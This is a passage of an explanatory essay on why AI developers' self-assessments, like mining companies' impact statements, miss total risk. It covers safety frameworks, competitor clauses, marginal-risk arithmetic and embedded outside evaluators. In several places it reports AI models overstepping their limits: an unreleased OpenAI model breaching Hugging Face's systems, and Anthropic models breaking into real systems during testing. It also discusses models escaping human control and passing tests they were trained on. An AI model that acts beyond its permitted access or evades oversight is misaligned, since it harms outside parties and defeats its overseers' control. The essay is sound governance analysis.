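For information, this is close to a pre-AI baseline, though it can still change. Once somebody posts a chatbot's answer on a public website, companies might argue that the information in it is available from another source. The exclusion covers only information, so it doesn't help a company whose model carries out a cyberattack itself.

Under the same definition, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The attacks in the example do $5 million of damage each, so even a thousand separate attacks, with total damage of $5 billion, would not meet the definition. The law's baseline resists risk creep, but the law leaves out harm that builds up through many small incidents.

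The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It lets a company do less testing, for example by not using outside evaluators, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The company must have good reason to consider the reference model's risks acceptable and must know enough about how that model works. A company usually knows this much about its own models but not about a competitor's closed model.

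This differs from an ordinary post-AI baseline because a dangerous model doesn't become an acceptable reference just by being on the market. Small increases could still add up if each new model served as the reference for the next. How far they add up would depend largely on how strictly regulators interpret "similarly".

The Code is more permissive about protecting a model's weights from theft, and exempts a company from its security commitment if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. The post-AI baseline makes sense here, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether the European rules let companies use competitors' models as a baseline for other safeguards, such as those that stop a model from helping with an attack.

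## Do the other causes recur when an AI developer assesses itself?

A convenient baseline is only one reason a mining company's assessment can miss the total harm. The company also decides how large an area to study, can't give its rivals orders, knows little about their plans and wants its own project to go ahead. The same is true of AI developers, although what they don't know about their rivals can mislead them in a different way.

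### What the assessment covers

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a study area is the set of models and dangers it chooses to examine. When companies release a new model, they often publish a system card describing the model's abilities and safety test results. A system card deals mainly with one release, like an impact statement for one mine.

Some harm happens before a model's release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced changes to its safety practices in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during testing. A study of what changes when the public gets a model would leave out both incidents.

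Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), sets a wider boundary. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a risk report on all its released models together. The report also covers models that only its staff use if their risks from misalignment or automated research significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. This limits gradual increases in risk for a while, because a series of slightly riskier internal models will eventually cross that threshold, but the next report then raises it.

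The reports cover Anthropic's own models and actions, and are required to discuss competitors only in certain circumstances. They also concentrate on the dangers for which the policy sets thresholds: chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work, and AI that automates research in sensitive fields. No threshold is specifically for cyberattacks, though Anthropic can add other dangers to a report. OpenAI has a cyber threshold, and first rated a model "Critical" on it in *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026. Adding up the two companies' risks would be difficult for the same reason as adding up the results of the oil sands assessments, which didn't all cover the same species.

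### What a company can know about its rivals

A mining company that knows nothing about its neighbours' plans tends to count them as zero, so it underestimates the total. An AI developer can instead argue that its rivals' models are already so dangerous that its own adds little. In that case, poor information about those models may lead it to exaggerate their danger.

Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025. Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. The six came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Some references were vague, but Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that they might lower their safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without similar protection.

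The reasoning is partly sensible, because strict safeguards on one model protect hardly anyone if criminals can get the same help from another.

Before a company can rely on this argument, it has to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model really has reached the dangerous level.
2. The competitor's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

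Williams and colleagues found that none of the frameworks explained how a company would do this.

Companies find it hard to judge even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter safeguards because it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the relevant threshold. To judge a rival's model, a company may have only press releases and test results that aren't comparable with its own. Sometimes it can't use the model at all. In September 2026, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public (AFP, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026).

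Safeguards are even harder to see from outside. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and others work before release, so nobody can find them by using the finished model. Two companies may also get equal protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues say that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring even their own safeguards.

A company that overestimates a rival's model or underestimates the rival's safeguards may lower its own safeguards, while the opposite mistakes leave them unchanged. So even an unbiased company would sometimes relax its safeguards wrongly, and competitive pressure gives companies a reason to believe the worst of their rivals.

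### When would the total risk stay the same?

Suppose a company has correctly worked out that a rival's unprotected model can help someone make a biological weapon, and that its own model is equally capable. The company still needs to know what would happen if it removed its own model's safeguards.

Williams and colleagues give three conditions for the risk of misuse to stay the same. Bad actors must already know about the unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. The researchers consider the first two questionable and the third unlikely.

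Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model, but only 60 know that the rival's model will help them. The other 40 use a famous chatbot that refuses their requests. If its owner removes the safeguards, those 40 get help they didn't have before, even though an equally dangerous model was already available.

The harm from accidents depends on the number of users. Suppose a chatbot without safeguards gives seriously harmful health advice to one user in a million. A rival with 10 million users harms 10 people. If a company with 50 million users drops to the same standard, it harms another 50, regardless of the 10 its rival already harms.

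Loss of control may add up in much the same way. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%. Williams and colleagues also worry that several escaped models could exchange code or make each other's behaviour worse.

The argument for lowering safeguards is therefore strongest for a narrow kind of misuse, where everyone who wants dangerous help already knows where to get it. Even then, many small reductions in safeguards could add up across the industry.

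Williams and colleagues also question whether a company could escape responsibility. They imagine a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, none of which protected him. Exposure at any two would be enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can correctly say that the worker would have become ill without exposure at that mine, just as each owner of the three polluting plants could make the same argument. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine owner liable.

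A company might be in a weaker legal position if it had recognised a danger, added safeguards and later removed them because a competitor had none. It could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. But Williams and colleagues don't offer a full legal analysis, and their asbestos example concerns an illness that has already happened. The example gives a reason to hold each company responsible, but it doesn't show that any one company's safeguards would have prevented the harm.

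### Waiting for everyone else

An AI developer can't make its rivals adopt safeguards, just as a mining company can't close its neighbours' roads. Several safety frameworks limit what the developer promises partly for this reason.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that certain safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The claim is plausible for security against theft, because a thief can steal the least protected of several similar models, but less plausible for accidents, since a company's safeguards protect its own users whatever its rivals do.

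An earlier version of the framework, from February 2025, had gone further, suggesting that Google DeepMind might not adopt its own protocols unless others did the same. The company removed that line in September but kept the option of weaker security for models no more capable than poorly secured public ones. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a year later Google raised security to level "2+" for three types of dangerous capability. This change doesn't by itself settle what the company would do if its rivals lagged behind.

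OpenAI added its clause on competitors in April 2025. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that before lowering its safeguards, the company would first rigorously confirm that a rival had released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would then have to conclude that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The rival's safeguards therefore still determine how far OpenAI can lower its own.

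The clause may not last, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. It still used the existing thresholds to rate Astra in September.

Anthropic has changed its position the most. In 2023, it reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. By October 2024, it could loosen them if another company was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic said its own contribution to the risk would then be small. It also promised to acknowledge the overall risk and to press the US government to act.

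Version 3.4 of the policy, which Anthropic (2026) still listed as current on 2 December, no longer has this clause. But concern about competitors now shapes the whole document. Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of other companies from its recommendations for the industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that some of these recommendations used to be commitments.

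Anthropic argues that a careful company could make the world less safe by pausing alone, because the least careful companies would then set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

The policy does let competitors' behaviour strengthen Anthropic's safeguards. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it alone will soon have a model able to automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, it must delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a similarly strong case, it must also match them. If a rival finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

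The two commitments to delay depend on information that Anthropic often won't have. One secretive competitor could prevent both from applying, because Anthropic couldn't be sure that it was ahead or that everyone else was careful. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to rely on its judgement. It also says it may pause in other circumstances.

Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A company evidently doesn't need authority over its rivals to hold back its own product.

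The policy also deals with part of the missing total. Anthropic promises to say when its models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the risk its rivals have already created. If it finds that the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that its own models add little to it, it must explain how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. Readers might then learn that the total risk was dangerous, but no company would have to reduce it.

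### Three companies and one disaster

A simple calculation shows how far a company's marginal risk can fall below the total risk. Suppose three companies are each 80% likely to build an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone, and each has a 10% chance of making its system safe. If the first such system is safe, it prevents dangerous ones from following. Otherwise, disaster follows.

The chance that at least one company succeeds in building such a system is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. The first system is unsafe 90% of the time, so the chance of disaster is 0.992 × 0.9 = 89.28%.

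If one company withdraws, the chance that at least one of the others succeeds is 1 − 0.2², or 96%, and the chance of disaster is 86.4%. Each company can therefore say that its withdrawal would reduce the risk by only 2.88 percentage points. The three reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total risk. If only one company had entered the field, it would have created a 72% chance of disaster.

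The 80% and 10% are invented. The calculation also assumes that the companies succeed or fail independently, that each is equally likely to be first, and that the others carry on exactly as before when one withdraws. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption | Risk with all three | Risk if one withdraws | Change in points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The original figures | 89.28% | 86.40% | −2.88 |
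| Each company is only 5% likely to build the system | 12.84% | 8.78% | −4.06 |
| All three succeed or fail together | 72.00% | 72.00% | 0 |
| The remaining two become more careful and double their chance of alignment to 20% | 89.28% | 76.80% | −12.48 |
| The company that withdraws had a 50% chance of alignment | 76.05% | 86.40% | +10.35 |

When each company is unlikely to build the system, their risks hardly overlap, so one company's withdrawal removes nearly a third of the total risk. But a withdrawal doesn't change the total if the companies all succeed or fail together, perhaps because they rely on the same technology.

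The last row gives figures for Anthropic's argument that a company much more careful than its rivals reduces the risk by staying in the race. The argument depends on the company correctly estimating its own chance of alignment. If it believes that chance is 50% when it is really 10%, it will think it is lowering the risk by more than 10 points while actually raising it by 2.88 points.

The calculation also treats each company's decision as independent of its rivals' decisions. Suppose a company's withdrawal has a 10% chance of persuading both rivals to stop for good. The expected reduction is then 0.1 × 89.28 + 0.9 × 2.88, or 11.52 points, four times the original figure. A company that cites its small marginal risk is assuming, perhaps without saying so, that it has no such influence.

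### Who writes the report?

An AI developer that estimates how careful it is also wants to release its model. At Anthropic, staff draft the risk report, then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the Responsible Scaling Policy, review and approve it. The same two people decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the models. For a mine, a government minister would make roughly these decisions, not the company's chief executive.

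When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the report must also be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board. Anthropic has at least recognised that arguments from marginal risk need more scrutiny than others.

An outside review in 2026 gives some evidence of how a company describes its own risk. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which it crosses if its models' capabilities improve, or it expects them to improve, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to that research. Automation must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

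In the public version of its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. The private version was less definite, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

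In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), the evaluator METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read the evidence more strongly and concluded that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version. A few days earlier, Anthropic had written in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

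Anthropic's public sentence may have been literally true, but the tiny gap between 1.97 and 2 mattered because 2 was the threshold. Under Anthropic's policy, crossing it requires a full outside review if the public report omits information readers need to judge the risk. Similarly, if a developer counts any loss above 5% as significant and reports 4.9%, the figure is correct, but readers may think the limit is further off than it is.

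Anthropic may have been less specific in public for reasons of confidentiality, so this doesn't prove that it slanted the report in its own favor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep useful information from other AI developers. Nobody outside Anthropic could have noticed the difference if it hadn't let METR see the private report. Companies that allow less access may look better simply because nobody can check. The case is at most one example of a company playing down something about its own models, and it doesn't test whether companies understate the total risk from all their models.

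*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve pairs of successive safety frameworks that companies wrote for themselves. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. The companies' own accounts did not clearly identify 70% of the weakenings, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment.

One would expect that pattern if companies preferred to publicise favourable changes. However, a company may have good reason to drop a rule that doesn't work, and Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings. One of Anthropic's Claude models did the first round of coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. Anthropic has published a full marked-up comparison with every revision since version 2.2, so readers can find each change in the text but have to work out for themselves which ones matter.

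Companies sometimes publish findings that go against their own interests. OpenAI rated Astra Critical, which obliged it to add stronger safeguards. Before that, it had paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. OpenAI said the new measures weren't simply a reaction to the Hugging Face breach, but it announced them after the breach, so it is hard to know how much it would have done otherwise. Self-interest doesn't decide every assessment. It probably matters most when the evidence is ambiguous and the result is close to a threshold.

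### Where the comparison with mines breaks down

Thousands of wells can each do a trivial amount of damage, but there are only a handful of leading AI developers, so each one adds noticeably to the total risk unless their risks overlap heavily. Suppose thirteen companies each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 12.2%, and removing one company lowers it to 11.4%, a drop of almost that company's full 1%. A small group should also find it easier to agree on limits than 1,500 well operators would, although companies in different countries may not trust each other to keep them.

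AI developers also have more control over timing. A mining company can't quickly undo the clearing of a forest, but an AI developer can keep a model in the laboratory, give it to a few trusted users first, or withdraw it later if it hasn't released the weights. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, stresses in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of the risk depends on how companies build AI and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. Delay still costs money, and a company that waits may watch its rivals release similar models, but its lack of authority over other companies doesn't excuse how it handles its own models.

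Twenty different companies cleared the forest in the invented example, but an AI developer may have released several of the models in its own baseline. This makes it easier for the developer to keep each step small. It also gives the developer less excuse for missing the total, because it has the records of its earlier models. Anthropic's risk reports, for example, must review past reports and any noteworthy changes in safeguards, which a mining company could not do for its neighbours.

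The biggest practical difference may be that AI developers have no equivalent of a caribou herd to count. Biologists can argue about whether 3,359 caribou is the right number, but they agree on what they are measuring. An AI developer that estimates the chance of a catastrophe is estimating the chance of something that has never happened, and no survey can show how much safety remains. Some harms, such as losses from cyberattacks, do leave records. For the rest, nobody can compare the companies' predictions with the state of a shared resource, so a series of slightly low estimates could go unnoticed for longer than a shrinking herd would.

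People also disagree about whether catastrophic risks from different models add up. If each model could fail for its own reasons, every new one adds nearly its full risk to the total. But if a catastrophe would come from a flaw in a method that every company uses, the second and third companies might add almost nothing to the probability, and fixing that flaw could protect them all.

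## Which changes would remove which cause?

If the government wants to fix the copper company's caribou assessment, it has several options, and each addresses a different reason the assessment leaves out some of the harm.

| Change | Cause it addresses | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator sets the study area | Convenient boundaries | Past losses and unannounced mines |
| Every company uses the same historical baseline | A degraded starting point | Future losses, and who should repair the old ones |
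| Companies must share their development plans | Missing information | Plans that nobody has made yet |
| Someone else chooses and pays the assessor | The interest in approval | A study that still covers only one mine |
| The government assesses the region and limits the total | Nobody's power over the total | Errors in the estimate for each mine |

Only the change in who chooses and pays the assessor has been tested in a randomised trial. That trial, in Gujarat, also added surprise checks and a bonus for accuracy. Support for the other changes comes from court rulings, case studies and argument.

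### Better rules for each project

If the regulator maps the herd's range before anyone applies, the company can't pick the study area that suits it. But a regulator can draw a poor boundary too, as the Yukon board did at Fyre Lake. A fixed study area also does nothing about project splitting unless the regulator combines the applications that belong together.

If the government set one historical baseline year for every developer, the developer's statement would have to mention the 600 missing caribou. This baseline should apply only to the total harm, because the developer's own effect looks even smaller when measured against the original herd.

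Requiring companies to share their plans would replace some of the zeros they enter for rivals' projects. To protect trade secrets, the regulator could collect the plans and publish only totals, such as the number of wells and the length of new road. Assessors would still need scenarios for mines that nobody has decided to build.

An independent assessor might correct the 8 if the true figure is 30. If the government made all of these changes, the minister would get a better account of the valley each time somebody applied, but could still only approve or refuse that one project.

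Most projects would also never get such a study. Noble wrote in 2010 that about 99% of Canada's federal assessments were screenings, the most basic kind, meant for routine work. If access roads and culverts were assessed at all, the assessors often had too little time or money to study cumulative effects.

### One study for the whole valley

In a regional assessment, a government or group of agencies studies everything that affects a region, ideally before companies apply to build there. Noble describes this as a change of viewpoint. The regional assessor starts with the herd, works out how it responds to all the pressures on it, and uses the answer to direct future development, whereas a project developer starts with the mine and asks what it adds to those pressures.

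Noble argues that this work is beyond the knowledge, capacity and mandate of a single developer. It requires regulators, companies and residents to share information and agree on the condition they want for the region.

Duinker and Greig, who designed the stream example, would do most of this work at the regional level. Several of the problems they identify are hard to fix within a project review, which focuses on approval, treats cumulative effects separately from the project's own effects and handles future development badly. A regional team is not seeking approval for a project of its own. It can study a threshold once for everyone and describe several possible futures without waiting for companies to announce their plans. Noble quotes Duinker and Greig's warning that continuing the existing kind of cumulative assessment "may be doing more harm than good", presumably because a weak study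 can reassure people without informing them.

They also want better cumulative analysis in project assessments, so they wouldn't simply transfer the job to governments. The reasons for keeping the developer's duty are strongest for large projects. A dam alone can use up much of the harm a region can tolerate, its developer can afford a serious study, and planners who wrote a regional assessment ten years earlier may not have foreseen the roads and drilling that follow the dam. For a culvert, checking that the work fits within the regional limit would probably be enough.

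Suppose the government decides that the valley must keep at least 350 of its 400 caribou. The herd could then lose 50, so the government could approve six mines that each reduce it by 8, but would refuse a seventh.

A regional limit works only if the estimate of 8 animals lost per mine is right. If each mine instead reduces the herd by 30, the six approved mines shrink it from 400 to 220. A government that counts the herd regularly could stop after the second mine, when 340 are left, but the herd would already be below the limit. So governments that set regional limits still need honest estimates of each project's effect.

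Keeping a running total doesn't by itself set a limit. Noble mentions a major river system in western Canada where authorities have allocated more than 100% of the water.

Tyack and colleagues suggest a method that could also deal with older damage. Managers first agree on goals for an animal population. They then trace how each human activity affects it, including indirectly through predators and prey, and choose signs of health to monitor. If the combined risk is too high, they look for a set of pressures that, if reduced, would make it acceptable. For the caribou, this might mean closing old logging roads instead of refusing the new mine, but no reviewer of the mine could order the roads closed.

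But this is more a research programme than a procedure a government could adopt next year. Tyack and colleagues write that neither the theory nor the data are good enough yet, and they call for investment in proportion to the economic scale of the activities that cause the damage.

### Cumulative thinking in every assessment

Sinclair, Doelle and Duinker object to treating cumulative effects as a separate job for a separate level of government. In their experience, an impact statement usually covers cumulative effects in a short chapter that is written to satisfy the law and invariably finds them insignificant. They want assessors to assume from the start that all of a project's effects are cumulative, because a river's fish may already be coping with a dam, industrial pollution and fishing when the next project begins.

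(Duinker helped write both proposals, so this is partly a change of emphasis by one of the same critics.)

The difference matters most for valued components like the trout, which the copper company could otherwise drop before the cumulative analysis. If the company had to begin with the condition of the trout, it would first learn how much damage they had already suffered. The same requirement would make the mill's owner count the water that the mine already takes.

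Sinclair and colleagues want cumulative thinking at every level, from single projects to whole regions, with the technical results from each level informing the others. That seems right, since a regional study won't prevent harm if project reviewers ignore it.

Sinclair and colleagues call their proposal a "mindset" and acknowledge that legislation can encourage but not create it. This is a serious weakness when the person who needs the mindset works for a company that wants approval. A new attitude also can't give the copper company access to its rivals' plans. Sinclair and colleagues leave open what roles developers, governments and the public should have, and what happens when approved projects leave no room for more or the predictions behind those approvals turn out to be wrong.

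If a valley has room for six mines and the government approves projects in the order they arrive, a poor mine that applies early can take the place of a better one that applies late. Companies might also exaggerate their plans to reserve a share of the valley's capacity. Sinclair and colleagues illustrated their approach with decisions around the Bay of Fundy, but an illustration can't show whether assessors who adopted the approach would protect more fish.

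### Cost, delay and political will

A regional assessment costs public money, while a company pays for much of the work in an ordinary review. The regional assessment also takes time. Suppose the study of the valley takes five years and the government approves one mine a year in the meantime, each reducing the herd by 8 caribou. When the limit of 350 takes effect, the herd is down to 360 and there is room for one more mine. If the government stops all approvals for those five years, it also delays projects that would have done hardly any harm. It could approve only small projects until the study is finished, but the harm from small projects can add up too, as it did with the 1,500 gas wells in southwest Saskatchewan.

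Waiting to adopt a strict limit makes it more expensive. Noble reports that companies held leases for current or future gas development on about 70% of the land in that part of Saskatchewan. A government that adopts a limit after granting the leases may have to compensate the holders or let them drill anyway.

A lack of political will may be the biggest obstacle, because a limit eventually requires a government to refuse something it wants. The Yukon and federal governments declined to set one for the Finlayson herd when they approved the Kudz Ze Kayah mine, and US officials have been removing requirements to study cumulative effects. Even willing officials may lack the authority. Noble points out that regional management isn't always within the powers of provincial or regional authorities. Courts can apply some pressure. The judge in *Yahey* ordered British Columbia to negotiate, but that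 ruling came after decades of damage and relied on a treaty.

### Adding up a series of AI models

An AI developer can fix the moving baseline without waiting for a government. In the six-release example, the last company would report that its model adds $6 million a year to the damage from existing models, that AI models together have added $46 million since 2023, and that the total is now $146 million.

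Readers would then see the total harm beside the developer's own contribution, but nobody would have to act on it, and the estimates would be no more reliable.

Outsiders can supply some absolute measurements. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, tested 18 models on 1,188 items from public safety tests covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Each model's grade is independent of how the others perform, so it doesn't improve when a rival releases a worse model.

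Even these grades depend on how the researchers score responses, because models scored 14 to 37 points lower (out of 100) when only the worst response to each item counted instead of the average. The grades also don't add up to a total, so a company with ten models could have the same grade as a company with one, even if the ten reach many more people. Emmerson and colleagues say the dashboard isn't a complete measure of systemic risk. Only ten of the 21 users they surveyed reported understanding what the scores don't represent.

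A running total across a company's own releases would solve the problem of small steps. Suppose two companies had taken turns releasing the six models. The first company's models would have added $8 million, $8 million and $6 million, for a total of $22 million, and the second company's would have added $24 million. If the $10 million limit applied to each company's running total, both would have needed safeguards from their second release onwards.

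But if six different companies had released one model each, none of their running totals would have passed the limit. Somebody would have to add up the figures from all six.

### Evaluators inside the companies

At the end of 2026, the most visible changes in AI involve outside evaluators. These changes address two causes, a company's interest in release and the public's lack of information.

Dario Amodei pledged in September to give evaluators continuing access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR had begun to receive it. Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that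 six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

OpenAI named four "embedded assessors" on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research and Transluce have published their own accounts, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* respectively. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the terms for the other two, METR and the interpretability company Goodfire.

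The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic and other companies signed in September, adds external auditors. On 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to hire one by the end of the month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) notes that the accord is not binding.

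| Assessor | Who chooses it | What it may examine | What the company may keep from the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | Certain sensitive findings |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control, in training, tests and internal use | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable |
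| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | OpenAI | The internal workings of models, mainly to help monitor and correct training | Confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the individual staff | A handful of models and selected alignment tests, for six weeks | Non-public information, and all results on models used only internally |
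| Auditors under the accord | Each company hires its own | "Model safety" | Not specified in the December announcement |

None of these assignments includes an estimate of the total risk from all developers' models. Even if every developer's report were perfect, each would describe only the risk from that developer's own models.

The depth of access also varies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access isn't comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors have very narrow assignments, that only two seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve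 OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz thinks the programme falls short of Altman's promise but welcomes it, since nobody was forcing OpenAI to do it.

The limits on publication could matter more than the limits on access. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, yet an unreleased OpenAI model was responsible for the breach at Hugging Face. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report, so at least someone other than the company's managers will see those results.

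Several assessors have negotiated the right to say publicly when a company's restrictions affected their conclusions. METR had this right in its October assessment of Anthropic, from which the company could remove any non-public information. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know that important evidence is missing, even though they can't check it.

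### Are the evaluators independent?

Money is less of a problem here than it was for the auditors in Gujarat. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot. Goodfire's case is less clear because OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its findings, and Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's role to contract work.

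But the company still chooses its outside reviewers. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR can't be a real check because Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would disqualify METR.

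These are good reasons to want someone other than the company to do the choosing, but Gyges goes too far in concluding that the arrangement is no check at all. METR publicly questioned Anthropic's August account of how fast AI was accelerating its research. It is still unknown whether METR would publish something far more damaging, and whether it would keep its access afterwards.

Even a fully independent auditor would need something definite to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk about auditing, because companies don't make standardised safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. A financial auditor can compare the accounts with bank records, but an AI auditor may have to rely on tests that the model learned to pass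 during the company's training.

Outside evaluators are in use, but nobody has tested whether they make companies' risk reports more accurate. A trial could copy part of the Gujarat design by having a second team repeat some of the first team's measurements without warning. With so few companies, though, it would be hard to learn much from randomly assigning them to different evaluation systems.

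### Judging the whole industry

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a regional study. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for this pilot. METR assessed the companies over the same month instead of waiting for each to release something. But the pilot covered only the risk that AI agents used inside the companies would act against their developers' intentions, and the companies took part voluntarily.

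A public body could cover more dangers and require every developer to supply data. It would also have to judge how far the risks overlap, which no company can do alone. Suppose thirteen companies each correctly report a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total chance is 1% if all of them would fail in the same circumstances, and 13% if no two would ever fail together. To choose a figure in between, the body would need to know which training methods and safeguards the companies have in common, and companies keep such information from each other.

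The US government's AI task force may produce something like an estimate of total risk. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026), so the report is due around the end of January 2027 if the period began in early October. The task force could complete that report without estimating the total, and the article's title suggests that new limits are not its main purpose. If it did publish a total, somebody would still have to decide how much risk is too much and which company has to hold back, just as a government that sets a limit for the caribou eventually has to refuse the seventh mine.
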